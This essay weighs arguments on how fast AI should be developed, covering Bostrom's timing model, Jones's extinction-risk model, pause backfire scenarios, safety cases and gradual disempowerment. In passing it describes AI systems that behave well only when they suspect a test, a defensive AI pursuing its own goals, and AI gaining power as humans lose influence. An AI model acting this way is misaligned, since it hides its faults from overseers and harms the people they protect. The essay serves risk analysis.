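If AI could cure most diseases, people it could have saved would die during any delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and forgoing superintelligence will not save them.

He assumes that people alive now can expect to live another 40 years on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

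(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The figure depends on the promise of extremely long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply when the alternative to launching now is never launching, but usually the alternative is to launch later. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety can improve during a delay. Under these models, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and to wait up to several years for most higher risks. He thinks the best plan would often be to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the real system.

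His model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. He gets the 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age of the world's population from life expectancy at birth. His timing models then assume a constant death rate, so one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, a five-year delay would lead to the deaths of just under 4% of the people alive now. The delay would be worth it for them if it reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%.

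The plan to hurry and then pause also requires that someone can stop at the right moment. Jakub Pachocki and others at the companies say that competition makes this hard, and a company that wins a race to superintelligence may have a rival only weeks behind. A system could also do harm before its makers decide to deploy it, as OpenAI's agents did.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom wrote in a reply to readers that he would not argue that this was the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Because the 2026 paper leaves out future generations, it can favour more haste than his 2014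 book without contradicting it.

A person who expects to die soon may sensibly accept a gamble that would be terrible for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes the related point that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. Some of the medical benefits of AI may not require the gamble. AlphaFold2, for example, advanced biology even though it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

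### How much risk greater wealth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and he stresses that these risk figures are made up. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his model, people should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%), after which the extra wealth no longer justifies the danger.

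How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use AI at all for any of these values, so a small change in assumptions can turn a strong case for AI into a strong case against it. The exception is AI that makes people live longer. Greater wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, but years of life gained can be compared directly with years of life lost. Jones therefore finds that large reductions in mortality could justify large risks.

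Jones is often cited in debates about pace, but his model shows how far to develop AI rather than how quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it implicitly sets ζ at 1, so the same progress in half the time would bring the same total risk. Under that assumption, a pause has value only if it makes later progress safer. Tom Houlden added this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

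### Whether defence needs stronger AI

Some people argue that slowing down would leave the world without the AI it needs to defend itself. Criminals can use existing models, and a better model might find and repair the flaws they exploit. Pachocki wants development to slow but accepts part of this argument. Bostrom adds that the dangers from existing AI are a state risk, and a pause would leave people exposed to them for longer.

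Bengio and colleagues reply that people have to learn how to make AI safe before they can rely on it for more powerful defences. A defensive system needs access to the computers it protects, so it could do great damage if it pursued goals of its own. This is a good reason not to trust an unreliable system with a power grid, but a weaker reason not to use a model that only suggests repairs for engineers to check.

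Faster progress also helps attackers by shortening defenders' head start. Suppose attackers are always one generation of models behind defenders, who need six months to repair the flaws each new model finds. If a new generation arrives once a year, defenders finish the repairs six months before attackers get the same abilities. If one arrives every four months, attackers get those abilities two months before the repairs are complete.

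Developers can treat attack and defence differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer germs may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Similarly, a company could give a new model to people who repair software before releasing it to anyone else.

### How a pause could backfire

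A pause in training larger models might lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2023 that chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these gains mean that the same money buys 3.5 times as much effective training each year as it did the year before. If developers stopped training larger models for three years but others kept improving chips and methods at these rates, the same budget would then buy about 43 times as much. Bostrom fears that the sudden advance would be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

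People who make this argument against a pause accept that sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress. Their argument supports slowing AI progress evenly, or raising a limit on training in small steps, more than it supports going at full speed. But it is a serious objection to a plan that stops all training for a fixed period and then removes every restriction at once.

A pause could also give the lead to less careful developers. Suppose a careful company would face a 10% risk of disaster if it built superintelligence now but only 5% if it waited, while a careless rival would face 20%. If the rival has an even chance of building it first during the delay, the overall risk rises to 12.5%. Waiting reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of being first is less than one in three. This is a strong argument against a company pausing alone, but a general pause with reliable inspections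 would stop the rival too.

Governments may find such an agreement hard to reach because they are racing each other. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* dismisses voluntary industry pauses as an answer and argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security. Yet it also warns that if one state loses control of its AI "in a hurried bid for superiority", every other state is in danger. The race is therefore also one of the best reasons to try to slow down.

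Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. An exception for national security could move research into the armed forces, where outsiders would have less oversight. Governments might need powerful surveillance to enforce the rules, or they might turn a short pause into a permanent ban. He does not say how likely these outcomes are, and he admits that calls for a pause could also have good effects, such as more money for safety research. His list is most useful for testing particular proposals.

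### Correcting faults along the way

Yann LeCun and others expect AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can correct faults as they did with jet aircraft. But gradual progress can still be fast. If an ability doubles every few months, each new model may be only slightly better than the last, yet new models may still arrive faster than people can inspect them. The comparison with aircraft works if people survive a failure and engineers can find its cause and fix it before the next design enters service.

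The last of these conditions depends directly on speed, but the others may fail at any speed. A system that behaves well only when it suspects a test may hide its faults, and no one could learn from a failure that killed everybody. Wiener noticed a similar problem with machines that might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machines could not learn from real wars, he wrote, because enough experience to train them "would probably see humanity already wiped out".

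Bengio and colleagues also want to learn from aviation, though more from its rules than from its history of crashes. They would require AI developers to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. A developer that couldn't make the case would have to wait. AI could then progress as fast as developers could make these cases, without anyone having to agree on the right speed beforehand.

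### When slow change is the danger

People could also lose control through slow change, even if nobody builds an AI that rebels and no model is much better than the last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers receive around 60% of national income. Companies have to make things people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need.

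If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this connection weakens. A company that keeps human workers or managers may lose to one that doesn't. A government that gets its taxes from the profits of AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can spend their wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which may make them richer. In the mild version, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the severe version, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

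Aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence to AI, because the makers may want to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people hand it over freely.

Slower progress would do little to reduce most of these pressures. Kulveit and colleagues mention that regulators may fail to keep up with AI, and more time would help them. But companies will want cheaper labour whether AI takes five years or fifty to provide it, and families have less reason to pay for training if they expect a machine to do the job eventually. Slow change may even be harder to resist, because each step looks reasonable, the economy is growing and there is no obvious moment to object.

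The argument is much less certain than its description of competition may suggest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could interrupt it, for example by voting for a government that limits what AI may do. They can also own shares in AI companies or tax them, which would give them some income if they lost their jobs. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil made the state rich. If a country needs strong institutions before a new source of wealth arrives, slower AI progress could give it time to build them, although it would still have to use that time.

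### What slower progress would change

One way to judge what speed adds to a danger is to imagine the same AI systems arriving over twice as many years. If the extra time alone would make people safer, speed is a cause of the danger. This is true when people need time to understand a system, learn from an earlier failure or pass a law, and when rushing makes each step more likely to go wrong. In these cases, slowing AI development would itself reduce the danger, as long as work on safeguards didn't slow down as well.

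Speed can aggravate dangers that have another source. The risk from a misaligned superintelligence comes from its goals and power, and fast progress makes it worse by leaving researchers less time to find a solution. In a race, competition tempts companies to cut corners and also makes them go faster. If a government slowed the companies down without reducing the competition, they might still do too little about safety. A slowdown helps in these cases only if somebody uses the extra time to improve alignment, prepare defences or agree on common rules.

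The pace of AI progress does not affect the danger if each step carries the same risk at any pace, as in Jones's model, or if nobody would find a way to control superintelligence however long they had. It also matters little to the danger from a machine that works too fast for anyone to supervise, and to most of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A speed limit like the one Dario Amodei wants would postpone these dangers without making them smaller, while people went on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. Reducing the dangers would require limits on how capable AI may become, as Sam Altman has proposed, or on which decisions people hand over to it.
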